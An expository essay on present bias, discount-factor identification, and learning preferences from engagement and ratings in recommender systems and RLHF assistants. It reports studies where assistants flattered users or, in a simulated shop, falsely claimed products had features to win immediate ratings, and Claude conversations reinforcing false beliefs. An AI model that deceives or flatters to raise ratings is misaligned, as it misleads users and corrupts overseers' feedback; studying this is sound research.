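The patient woman and the present-biased woman differ only in the last column. The present-biased woman is more willing to agree in advance because β then discounts the cost as well as the benefit.

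Field data rarely include offers like the third. Abbring and colleagues asked whether exclusion restrictions alone could separate β from γ, assuming that people are sophisticated. They found that an economist needs at least two restrictions and three periods. With two periods, people compare only now with the next period, which they weight by βγ, so the economist can learn only the product. With three periods, the choice in the first period also depends on how people now weigh the second period against the third, and that comparison depends only on γ.

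In principle this is usually enough to narrow β and γ down to a few pairs of values. To test this, the researchers simulated a million people choosing over three periods, with β = 0.80 and γ = 0.50. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both numbers. They then drew 100 data sets with ordinary sampling error and estimated β and γ from each. The product βγ came out close to 0.40, but the separate estimates were scattered along the curve βγ = 0.40.

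One end of that curve describes a perfectly patient person with a severe present bias (β = 0.4, γ = 1), and the other an unbiased person who is very impatient (β = 1, γ = 0.4). A helper who wanted to correct for present bias would give the next period full weight for the first person and a weight of 0.4 for the second. If a million people are too few to tell these two cases apart reliably, a field study with a few thousand is unlikely to do so unless its data are more informative than those in the simulation. Laibson and two co-authors ran into a similar problem in 2007 with a model of lifetime saving.

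When Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model to the simulated choices, they got a discount factor of 0.40. An economist who left out present bias would get a precise estimate and read it as pure impatience. The margarine figure of 0.41 could reflect the same mistake. To check, the researchers extended the margarine analysis to include present bias, with 3,400 usable pairs of price situations. They say that β and γ were again hard to separate, but the published text omits the estimates because the surviving authors no longer have access to the data.

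### Mammograms and mosquito nets

Preventive health care is a good setting for studying present bias because the cost or discomfort is immediate and the benefit comes much later, if at all. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) studied women's decisions to have a mammogram. Their model allows a woman to be partly naive, so it has three discounting parameters: γ, her actual β, and the β she expects to have later. A woman who puts off the appointment may think the scan isn't worth having, may discount its benefits heavily, or may be present-biased and expect to go next year.

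Fang and Wang relied on exclusion restrictions to separate these explanations. A suitable variable would change a woman's expected future health without changing how unpleasant the scan is. A family history of illness might qualify, unless it also makes the appointment more frightening.

Fang and Wang claimed that such restrictions determine all the parameters for almost every data set their model could generate. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, call this claim void. The model gives more equations than unknowns, and the proof uses a theorem which implies that, for almost every conceivable data set, no parameters satisfy all the equations. Fang and Wang reasoned that because their data came from the model, the true parameters must satisfy the equations, and no others could. But the theorem allows a small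 set of exceptions, which includes every data set the model can generate, so it doesn't show how many sets of parameters fit such data.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate the mistake with three measurements, each equal to the sum of the same two unknown numbers. This gives three equations in two unknowns, and three numbers picked at random would almost never satisfy them. By the mistaken argument, this would mean that the measurements determine both unknowns, when they determine only the sum. The worry about β and γ is similar, except that the data mostly determine their product.

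None of this shows that Fang and Wang's estimates are wrong. In 2019, Abbring and Daljord called it an open question whether partly naive preferences can be identified, and Abbring and colleagues later thought the mammography model might be identified after all. Even if it is, their simulation suggests that the estimates would be imprecise, because they had trouble separating two discounting parameters and Fang and Wang's model has three.

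Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi studied demand for insecticide-treated mosquito nets, where it is again unclear whether people who don't buy undervalue the protection or keep putting off the expense. According to Abbring and colleagues, the three researchers proved that certain exclusion restrictions uniquely determine the discounting parameters in a three-period model, even for people who are partly naive. This gives their study a firmer basis than the mammography study has. Abbring and colleagues' own results allow for longer tasks and a wider range of restrictions, but only if everyone is sophisticated, so the naive woman at the gym, who most needs help, would fit Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi's model but fall outside Abbring and colleagues' results.

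### What a value-learning system could use

To separate impatience from low valuation, a system needs data on the same person, or similar people, making a choice with the same immediate consequences but different later ones. More records of the original choice won't help. A gym could provide this evidence by randomly varying when a discount on next year's fee takes effect. A system that only observes behaviour may have to rely on a rule change or a kink in a price schedule.

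To find present bias, Abbring and colleagues recommend looking more directly for preference reversals and for people who pay to restrict their later choices. At the time, they knew of no dynamic discrete choice study that had formally based its identification on such commitments. The experiments with people showed that revised choices alone are weak evidence and that few people pay for commitment, so offering commitment at several prices would give the system more information.

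The system also needs evidence about beliefs. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models normally assume that people know the true probabilities of what will happen to them. Suppose a patient, unbiased woman values the benefit at 4 but thinks it has only an even chance of arriving. She would accept each of the three offers in the table 73 per cent of the time, the same as the patient woman who values it at 2. If the benefit is certain, the system could tell the two women apart by telling them so. The doubtful woman would start accepting about 95 per cent of the time, provided she believed what she was told, and the other woman's choices would not change.

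Some of the remaining assumptions can't be tested with choice data. An exclusion restriction is partly testable, because the economist can reject it if no discount factor between 0 and 1 satisfies its equation. But a false restriction may also fit the data perfectly. If petrol customers enjoy getting close to a full card, a pleasure worth 1.39 would explain all their extra purchases, even if they gave next week no weight. The economist would still calculate a discount factor of 0.6 and couldn't detect the error from the sales records.

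Estimates of discounting also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise, the part of utility that economists don't observe. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that if economists assume almost nothing about this distribution, every discount factor fits the data. Economists also usually set the utility of one option, such as not buying, to zero in every state. Choice data alone can't refute this assumption, but the assumption can change what the model predicts when circumstances change, which is when an assistant most needs accurate predictions.

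Changing tastes can also look like present bias, as in the smoker's case. Economists can rule out this explanation only by assuming that a person's tastes stay the same or change in a way the economists already know.

Finally, these methods need accurate choice probabilities, which researchers usually get by pooling data from many people. A woman who decides about a mammogram once a year makes only 20 decisions in 20 years, and her health and beliefs change over that time. A system estimating her β would have to take most of its evidence from other women, and the spread of estimates in the typing experiment suggests that the result could easily be wrong for her.

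## Evidence from recommender systems and AI assistants

A video app may record hundreds of a woman's choices in an evening, whereas she decides about a mammogram only once a year. Most of the app's data, however, consists of immediate reactions, such as what she clicked, how long she stayed and whether she pressed the thumbs-up button. A recommender system, the program that chooses what an app shows next, usually learns to show more of whatever got these reactions. Developers train AI assistants partly on the same kind of evidence. If her reactions reflect present bias, the system wrongly treats the bias as part of her preferences and changes what she sees next to match.

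### A model in which longer sessions can be worse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, the platform aims to make users happy rather than to profit from them, but it can observe only engagement, meaning how long they stay.

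Like Peysakhovich's simulated agents, each user has two systems. System 2 is reflective, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. It gets an average value of v from each item but gives up 1 unit of value from whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but it still gives up 1 unit for each. System 1 reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item is "moreish" and the user moves on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether the user leaves.

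A session therefore has a phase in which she is interested, lasting 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a phase in which she has had enough but can't stop, lasting p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose each video on an app is worth 2 and q is 0.8, so she wants to watch five on average. The table shows what happens if the platform changes its content.

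| Content | Videos watched per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0, q = 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.75) | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate (p = 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| Any more moreish than that | 0 | 0 |
| Holds her interest longer (p = 0, q = 0.875) | 8 | 8 |

Two of these changes raise the average session to eight videos. One leaves her with a value of 2 and the other with a value of 8, but the platform cannot distinguish them using session lengths. If it keeps making its videos more moreish for as long as engagement rises, she ends up watching ten videos per session and getting a value of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this strategy reduces her value to zero whatever v and q are at the start, provided she wanted to visit in the first place. If the platform then makes the videos slightly more moreish,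 she deletes the app, even though her engagement had only risen until then.

She quits because her system 2 is sophisticated and foresees how a visit will go. A naive user, who always expects to leave when she has had enough, would give no such warning. She would keep coming back even at p = 0.9, watching 14 videos a visit and ending each visit 4 worse off.

Moreish content can benefit users. Suppose the funniest videos are both more moreish and more valuable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. A platform that removed everything people found hard to stop watching would therefore make this user worse off. To find the best level of p, the platform needs information about value that session lengths do not contain.

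As in Peysakhovich's model, these totals leave out system 1's enjoyment. If it counted, the longer sessions would look less wasteful.

### Combining ratings with clicks

Ratings are an obvious source of additional information. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two numbers for each user, *enrichment* (the value she really gets from it) and *temptation* (its immediate pull). Her choices and ratings both depend on a weighted average of the two, but enrichment has more weight in the ratings because people usually think harder about a rating than about a click.

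Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a reality show has 3 and 9. If a viewer's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation the rest, the documentary scores 3.5 and the reality show 7.5, so she watches the reality show. If her ratings give enrichment a weight of 0.75, the scores are 6.5 and 4.5, so she rates the documentary higher. An observer who knows both weights can calculate enrichment as (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2, which gives 8 for the documentary and 3 for the reality show.

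In practice the observer has to estimate the weights too, and for a single person many weights fit equally well. If her ratings reflected only enrichment and her choices only temptation, the same scores would mean that the documentary has an enrichment of 6.5 and a temptation of 3.5. Anwar and colleagues narrow the possibilities by describing all users and items with a few shared features. Their program adjusts the features, the weights and the appeal of whatever people do away from the platform until its predictions match the recorded ratings and choices as closely as possible. The method still relies on ratings being more reflective than choices. If someone clicks on what she values and gives high ratings to films that make her look cultured, the program will classify what she values as temptation.

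Even a platform that knew the enrichment of every film could not simply recommend the most enriching ones. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's postal service and returned it unwatched four months later. (He or she finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.) Anwar and colleagues therefore have the platform choose the item with the highest value of

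chance she picks it × its enrichment + chance she doesn't × average enrichment of what she does instead

They prove that this rule is the best possible if the platform knows everything except which alternative she has at that moment.

Suppose she would pick the documentary 10 per cent of the time, a popular science programme, with an enrichment of 6, about 60 per cent of the time, and the reality show 90 per cent of the time. If she would otherwise scroll through her phone, with an enrichment of 2, the expected enrichment from recommending each is 2.6, 4.4 and 2.9, so the platform should recommend the science programme. If she would otherwise revise for an examination, with an enrichment of 9, and the chances stay the same, the figures are 8.9, 7.2 and 3.6. The platform should then recommend the documentary, because she will probably turn it down and go back to work.

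In simulations with 1,000 users, this method gave people more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. It also did best in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were recommended and which they chose, so the researchers simulated the choices from the dates of the ratings and assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. They then tested the recommender on simulated users built from their own estimates. These results show that the method works if the model is right, but they are not evidence that temptation explains what real people watch.

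### How far ahead a user must look

A user could also try to teach the algorithm herself by refusing what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort.

In one of his examples, a user wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer 8. The service favours the singer because she listens for longer to those songs, and it plays them by default because enough other users want them. If she accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but the service learns what she wants and plays calm music every time afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so she should refuse only if γ is above 0.8.

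Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than 5 interactions. In general, where the default goes against her, she can steer the algorithm only if

horizon > value of what she wants / (value of what she wants − value of the temptation)

If the singer were worth 9, the user would need a horizon of more than 10. A better temptation leaves her less to gain by avoiding it, so she has to look further ahead for the effort to be worthwhile. A user with a shorter horizon accepts what the algorithm offers, and it never learns that she wanted something else.

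A button that lets her register disinterest with little inconvenience makes this easier. Suppose pressing it subtracts 1 from the value she gets, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can then show her disinterest by pressing the button while still playing the singer about half the time. That is worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 to her now instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

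Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, discount exponentially and commit to a strategy, and that the algorithm knows the strategies. His result doesn't cover present-biased users, whose case is worse. For a naive listener with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, γ alone gives a horizon of 10, twice what she needs. But putting off the refusal until next time gains her 8 today, and she values the resulting loss at only 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4, so she plays the singer and intends to refuse next time. She faces the same comparison each time, so the algorithm sees her accept repeatedly even though she always intends to refuse the next time.

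### Measurements of phone and social media use

These models do not show how large the problem is among real users. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) tried to measure it in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and recorded how long they spent on social media and a few other apps. They let a randomly chosen group set their own daily time limits, and separately paid some participants to cut down for three weeks.

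Participants who could set limits used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 16 per cent. Such limits are commitment devices, so the reduction is evidence of a self-control problem that people at least partly foresee. Participants who had been paid to cut down still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The three economists modelled both temptation and habit, and attributed 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems. This is larger than the effect of the limits because the model allows for temptation that people fail to foresee, and for habits, through which a lapse on one day increases use in later weeks.

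The 16 per cent figure is an experimental result, but the 31 per cent estimate depends on the model. Some participants may have set limits out of curiosity or because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The estimate also assumes that people's true preferences are the ones they have when they set a limit, not the ones they have when they later reach it. If the estimate is roughly right, a recommender that treats every minute of use as a sign of preference is wrong about nearly a third of those minutes, and the experiment does not identify which ones.

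The gap appears in what people choose as well as in how long they stay. Anwar and colleagues cite Milkman and colleagues' study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, in which the films people added to their queues differed from those they watched first.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, to compare engagement with what people say they want. They asked each user about tweets selected by the platform's engagement-based ranking and tweets from a chronological feed of the accounts that user followed. The ranking favoured emotionally charged tweets hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of the results, people felt fewer negative emotions and greater satisfaction when political tweets were chosen by stated preference.

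The audit shows that clicks and survey answers can favour different tweets, but it doesn't show which of the two measures is closer to what a user values. People may tell a researcher that they dislike angry tweets because they think they ought to. The audit's participants also answered soon after reading, without the benefit of hindsight. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced hostile content but could also show people fewer views they disagreed with.

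### Assistants trained on immediate approval

Many AI assistants are trained partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. A program called a reward model then scores each answer, on the assumption that raters are Boltzmann-rational and that the scores are the values they compare. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Raters usually judge the answers as soon as they have read them, before anybody has acted on the advice.

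In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Tests with a small number of users before the release had looked favourable. This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

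Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of delaying the customer's rating of an AI assistant. An assistant can earn a better immediate rating by helping a customer choose well, or by making her expect too much of a bad choice. In the study's simulated shop, the assistant could see the features of three products but the customer could not. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a feature she needed. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

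When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings from a language model playing the customer, satisfaction rose while the true score of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant said that two of the televisions had it when none did. Liang and colleagues then had a language model simulate the customer's decision and its outcome before the rating. With this training, exaggerating doesn't raise the assistant's rating, because its claims can't give the simulated television a feature it lacks. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

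In the experiment, 200 people each received a requirement, questioned one of the two kinds of assistant and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the assistant immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
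|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, although one assistant was much worse. There is good reason to trust the later rating, because participants had by then learned a relevant fact. But the result is poor evidence about present bias. The experimenters assigned the requirements, nobody had to use the television, and people lowered their ratings because they had been misled, not because they had stopped giving too much weight to the present. In the phone experiment, by contrast, people who exceeded the time they had meant to spend already knew what the apps were like, and they learned nothing that would explain the difference.

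Delaying a rating can therefore correct two kinds of error, and a developer who sees a rating fall may not know which error was corrected. The later rating is better informed if the user has learned something. But if she is only further from the temptation, preferring the later rating requires another assumption.

### Approval and regret among users of assistants

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to show different levels of sycophancy, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6 per cent, and the most sycophantic one 8.7 per cent.

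About 200 people then discussed political topics with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for advice on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

The people who gave these ratings had not seen the factual test, so the accuracy figures don't show that their ratings were a mistake. They had used the assistant either to discuss questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, or to improve an email. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, and it makes sense to prefer the more pleasant of two equally useful assistants. Naveed and Fain collected ratings only right after the task, so they could not tell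 whether anybody later wished for blunter advice.

Over time, an assistant that people like may affect other parts of their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Over the three weeks, users became nearly as likely to ask the sycophantic assistant for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their offline social lives.

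A rating at the end of a conversation would miss this later drop in satisfaction, but the drop isn't the same as regret. Someone may find her friends less satisfying because she has got used to flattery, or because the assistant has shown her how little they listen. We can't tell from the drop alone which comparison she would endorse.

Evidence on regret in ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. An automatic classifier looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

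In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. They often regretted it immediately, and some wrote "It wasn't me."

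This resembles a preference reversal, in which users approve of a message before sending it and regret it afterwards, but Sharma and colleagues did not follow the same people from one rating to the next. They also identified actual harm partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are almost guaranteed. Users who were glad they had sent a message had no reason to come back and say so, and the classifier could not detect regret that users kept to themselves. The higher ratings for risky conversations are also hard to interpret, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

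One of their results counts against relying on later approval. When users had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, such as a conspiracy theory, their ratings were above average. Most of these users kept believing it and expressed no regret, even though they had acted on the belief by ending relationships or confronting people. Their later judgement was no better than their earlier one because they never found out that they were wrong.

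Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce users' preference for such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard Anthropic reward model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked did not change substantially as the sets grew. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it may have favoured disempowering ones less than users did, but it did not reliably select against them.

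### Giving less weight to biased ratings

A developer who can't wait for later ratings could try to identify the unreliable ones as they come in. RLHF normally uses the same inverse temperature λ for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose to give each comparison its own. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

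λ = 1/(1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which λ falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that the judge considers 10 per cent likely to be biased gets a λ of 0.98, and one it considers 90 per cent likely gets 0.02. With λ near zero, a comparison has hardly any influence on the reward model.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to elicit biases. Each had a sound answer and a biased one, and they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Their model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training on these labels, about 1.8 per cent after training with a fixed λ, and 67.6 per cent after training with a varying λ. Fixed values between 0.1 and 1 all did equally badly, which fits Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong λ merely rescales the inferred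 rewards if it is the same for every choice. Varying λ from one choice to another changes how much each choice affects the inferred rewards.

The improvement depended on how often the judge recognised each kind of bias. Compared with a fixed λ, sound answers became at least 80 percentage points more common for the 21 kinds that it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most 1 point more common for the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time.

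The researchers constructed the biased preferences in this experiment by switching labels, rather than collecting them from people, and every question had a sound answer against which to check the result. In one example, the question is whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist, and only one answer can be right. There is no such check for a user who enjoys reassurance tonight but next month might wish they had received criticism instead. The judge would have to be told, or assume, that wanting reassurance is a bias.

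The method also treats bias as noise. Chan and colleagues found that a correct model of a bias can extract information from biased choices, and lowering λ discards most of that information. If a user gives a high rating whenever the assistant tells her to put off a difficult conversation, a model of present bias might infer how much she dreads the conversation and how much she still wants to have it. With λ near zero, the reward model would learn almost nothing about either.

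## Which choices should count when a person's choices conflict

A woman sets a 30-minute limit on a video app every morning and overrides it every evening. A developer with a perfect model of her behaviour could predict both choices but would still have to decide which one the app should serve. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching her for longer won't settle this without a normative assumption.

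Suppose another half-hour of videos tonight gives her pleasure worth 6 but leaves her tired tomorrow, which is worth −8. She is present-biased, so she multiplies all future values by β = 0.7, with no other discounting. In the evening she values watching more at 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, but that morning, when both the pleasure and the tiredness are still in the future, she values it at 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4.

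The developer can interpret this conflict in three ways. If her choices vary randomly around a single preference, the app should average them. If one of the choices reflects a bias, the app should correct for it. If she really wants two incompatible things, the app should allow for both.

### Averaging her choices

Averaging works when errors in one direction are about as common as errors in the other. Her morning and evening choices differ systematically, so the average depends on how many of each the app records. She sets the limit once a day. If the app asks her three times each evening whether to continue, and she agrees every time, it records three choices in favour of more videos for every one against. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with λ = 1 would infer that she values continuing ln 3, or about 1.1, more than stopping. If the app asked her only once an evening, the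 observer would infer that she is indifferent.

Averaging can also hide preferences that are quite predictable. Suppose she chooses a run over a film 70 per cent of the time, and chooses a film over videos and videos over a run just as often. These preferences are *intransitive*, meaning they go round in a circle. She may not be choosing carelessly. She may compare the options on health, enjoyment and time, and usually pick whichever wins on two of the three. The run is healthier than the film and takes less time, the film is healthier than the videos and more enjoyable, and the videos are more enjoyable than the run and take less time.

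The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual choice for reward models in RLHF, gives each option one score, r. It sets the probability of choosing x over y at 1/(1 + exp(−(r_x − r_y))), which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If a person chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time, r_x must exceed r_y by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The run would have to score 0.85 more than the film, the film 0.85 more than the videos, and the videos 0.85 more than the run, which is impossible because the run would then score about 2.5 more than itself. The best fit gives all three the same score, which predicts 50 per cent for every pair. More data would only make the developer more confident that the person has no preference.

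Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, such a model ranks options by their *Borda score*, the probability that people prefer an option to a randomly drawn alternative. In the circle, each option beats one rival 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, so all three have a Borda score of 50 per cent.

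The Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the data. If the developer adds a second film almost identical to the first, the run beats two options and loses to one, which raises its score to about 57 per cent. The films stay at 50 and the videos fall to 43. The model now ranks the run first, although her preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

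In RLHF, the comparisons usually come from many people, so the combined preferences can form a circle even if each person is consistent. If a third of raters rank the options by health, a third by enjoyment and a third by time, two-thirds will prefer the run to the film, and two-thirds will likewise prefer each other option in the circle to the next. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats such disagreement as noisy observations of one common truth.

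### Keeping the pairwise preferences

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a single score. They train a model to predict, for any two answers to a prompt, the probability that a person will prefer one to the other, so it can represent the circle exactly. Without a score to maximise, they need another way to choose answers. They set up a game in which two policies each propose an answer, and each tries to make its own answer the preferred one. They look for the policy π that solves

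max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This gives a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. No other policy beats the solution more than half the time.

If an assistant always recommended the run, a rival could win 70 per cent of the time by recommending videos. If the assistant instead recommended each option a third of the time, a rival that always recommended videos would win 70 per cent of the time against the run, 30 per cent against the film and 50 per cent against videos, for an average of 50 per cent.

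The two methods can give very different results when some preferences in the circle are stronger than others. Suppose she chooses the run over the film 90 per cent of the time, the film over videos 70 per cent and videos over the run 60 per cent. The run has the highest Borda score, 65 per cent, so a single-score model always recommends it. The Nash solution recommends videos 57 per cent of the time, the run 29 per cent and the film 14 per cent. Videos get the largest share because they narrowly beat the run, while the film, which beats videos, loses heavily to the run.

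Munos and colleagues value the Nash solution partly because it reflects a divided population. In their example with three groups of nearly equal size, a reward model picks a single option for everyone and switches to another when the groups' shares change slightly. The Nash solution continues to choose each option about a third of the time.

One drawback is that the recommendations become random, so a woman who asks a Nash-trained assistant twice how to spend her evening may get two different answers. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to choose among options at random when no option wins a majority against each of the others, and proposes a game in which the players move one after the other instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a policy that always gives the same answer cannot represent a lack of consensus.

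Developers also give up a measure of how much each choice matters. The pairwise probabilities show that she usually prefers a run to a film, but not how much she loses by missing the run. An assistant can't use these probabilities to weigh tonight's pleasure against tomorrow's tiredness unless she has compared whole plans.

The equilibrium is also hard to compute. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that existing algorithms typically add a term that biases the result away from the original game's equilibrium. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, they prove that one algorithm reaches the equilibrium without this term if some equilibrium gives every option a nonzero probability.

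*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to games with more than two players, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends it to image generators. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps the pairwise preferences, representing them as a weighted graph. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among 128 candidate answers to each prompt. Answers chosen by the Nash method had an expected win rate of 68 per cent against the answer that people had preferred, compared with 64 per cent for answers with the highest Bradley–Terry score. This modest gain may come from better predictions of ordinary preferences rather than from any circular preferences in the data.

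These methods don't help with the woman's time limit. She has only two options, so her preferences can't form a circle, and she makes three evening choices for every morning one, so the Nash solution is to play more videos every time. If the model also had the time of day as an input, it would learn to recommend setting the limit in the morning and removing it in the evening. That would describe her conflict accurately, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about it.

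### The long-run view and equal standing

Many economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic model judge people's welfare by the *long-run criterion*, which keeps γ and sets β to 1. By this standard, continuing to watch leaves the woman worse off by 8 − 6 = 2 every evening, so the app should help her stop.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out the arguments on each side. One argument for trusting the morning choice is that she makes it at a distance from the experience, so it doesn't trigger the processes that cause lapses of self-control. The counterargument, which favours the evening choice, is that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and intellectualise it too much from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle the argument.

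Some evidence suggests that choosing in advance doesn't make people neutral. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack for the following week. Whatever time the snack was due to arrive, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Every snack was a week away, so a preference for immediate rewards can't explain the difference. It probably arose because hungry people imagine being hungry more vividly. Likewise, the woman with the app may underestimate over breakfast how much she will want to relax at night.

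Another position is that a person's choices at different moments count equally, as though different selves made them. Under the *multi-self Pareto criterion*, one outcome is better than another only if every self prefers it. Neither outcome is better in this case, because the morning self prefers to stop and the evening self prefers to keep watching.

Bernheim and Rangel point out an odd consequence of the usual version of this test, which assumes that each self cares only about the present and the future. If someone saves all her money for the last day of her life, any earlier spending would make her last self worse off, so no change counts as an improvement. This holds even if she has no present bias and would have objected to saving it all on every earlier day.

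### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel propose to rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They distinguish the options from *ancillary conditions*, such as which option is the default and when the person chooses. These are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner should disregard in judging the outcome.

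A woman plans to wait for 110 dollars on day 31, but takes 100 dollars when day 30 comes. She has chosen each sum when the other was available, so the rule doesn't rank one above the other. For the same reason, it doesn't rank stopping after 30 minutes against continuing to watch.

Someone might object that the woman never contradicted herself, because "100 dollars chosen on day 30" and "100 dollars chosen a month ahead" are different options. Bernheim and Rangel reply that her choices would then give a planner no guidance, because if an option includes who chooses it and when, a planner choosing for her faces options that she never had.

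The rule can deal with some intransitive choices. Suppose she always chooses the run over the film, the film over videos, and videos over the run. If an observer knows only this, the rule ranks the options in a circle. If he then offers her all three and she takes the run, she has chosen the run when videos were available and videos when the run was, so the rule no longer ranks those two. It still ranks the run above the film and the film above videos, so the ranking is no longer circular. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circle if the observer knows what she would choose from every finite set of options.

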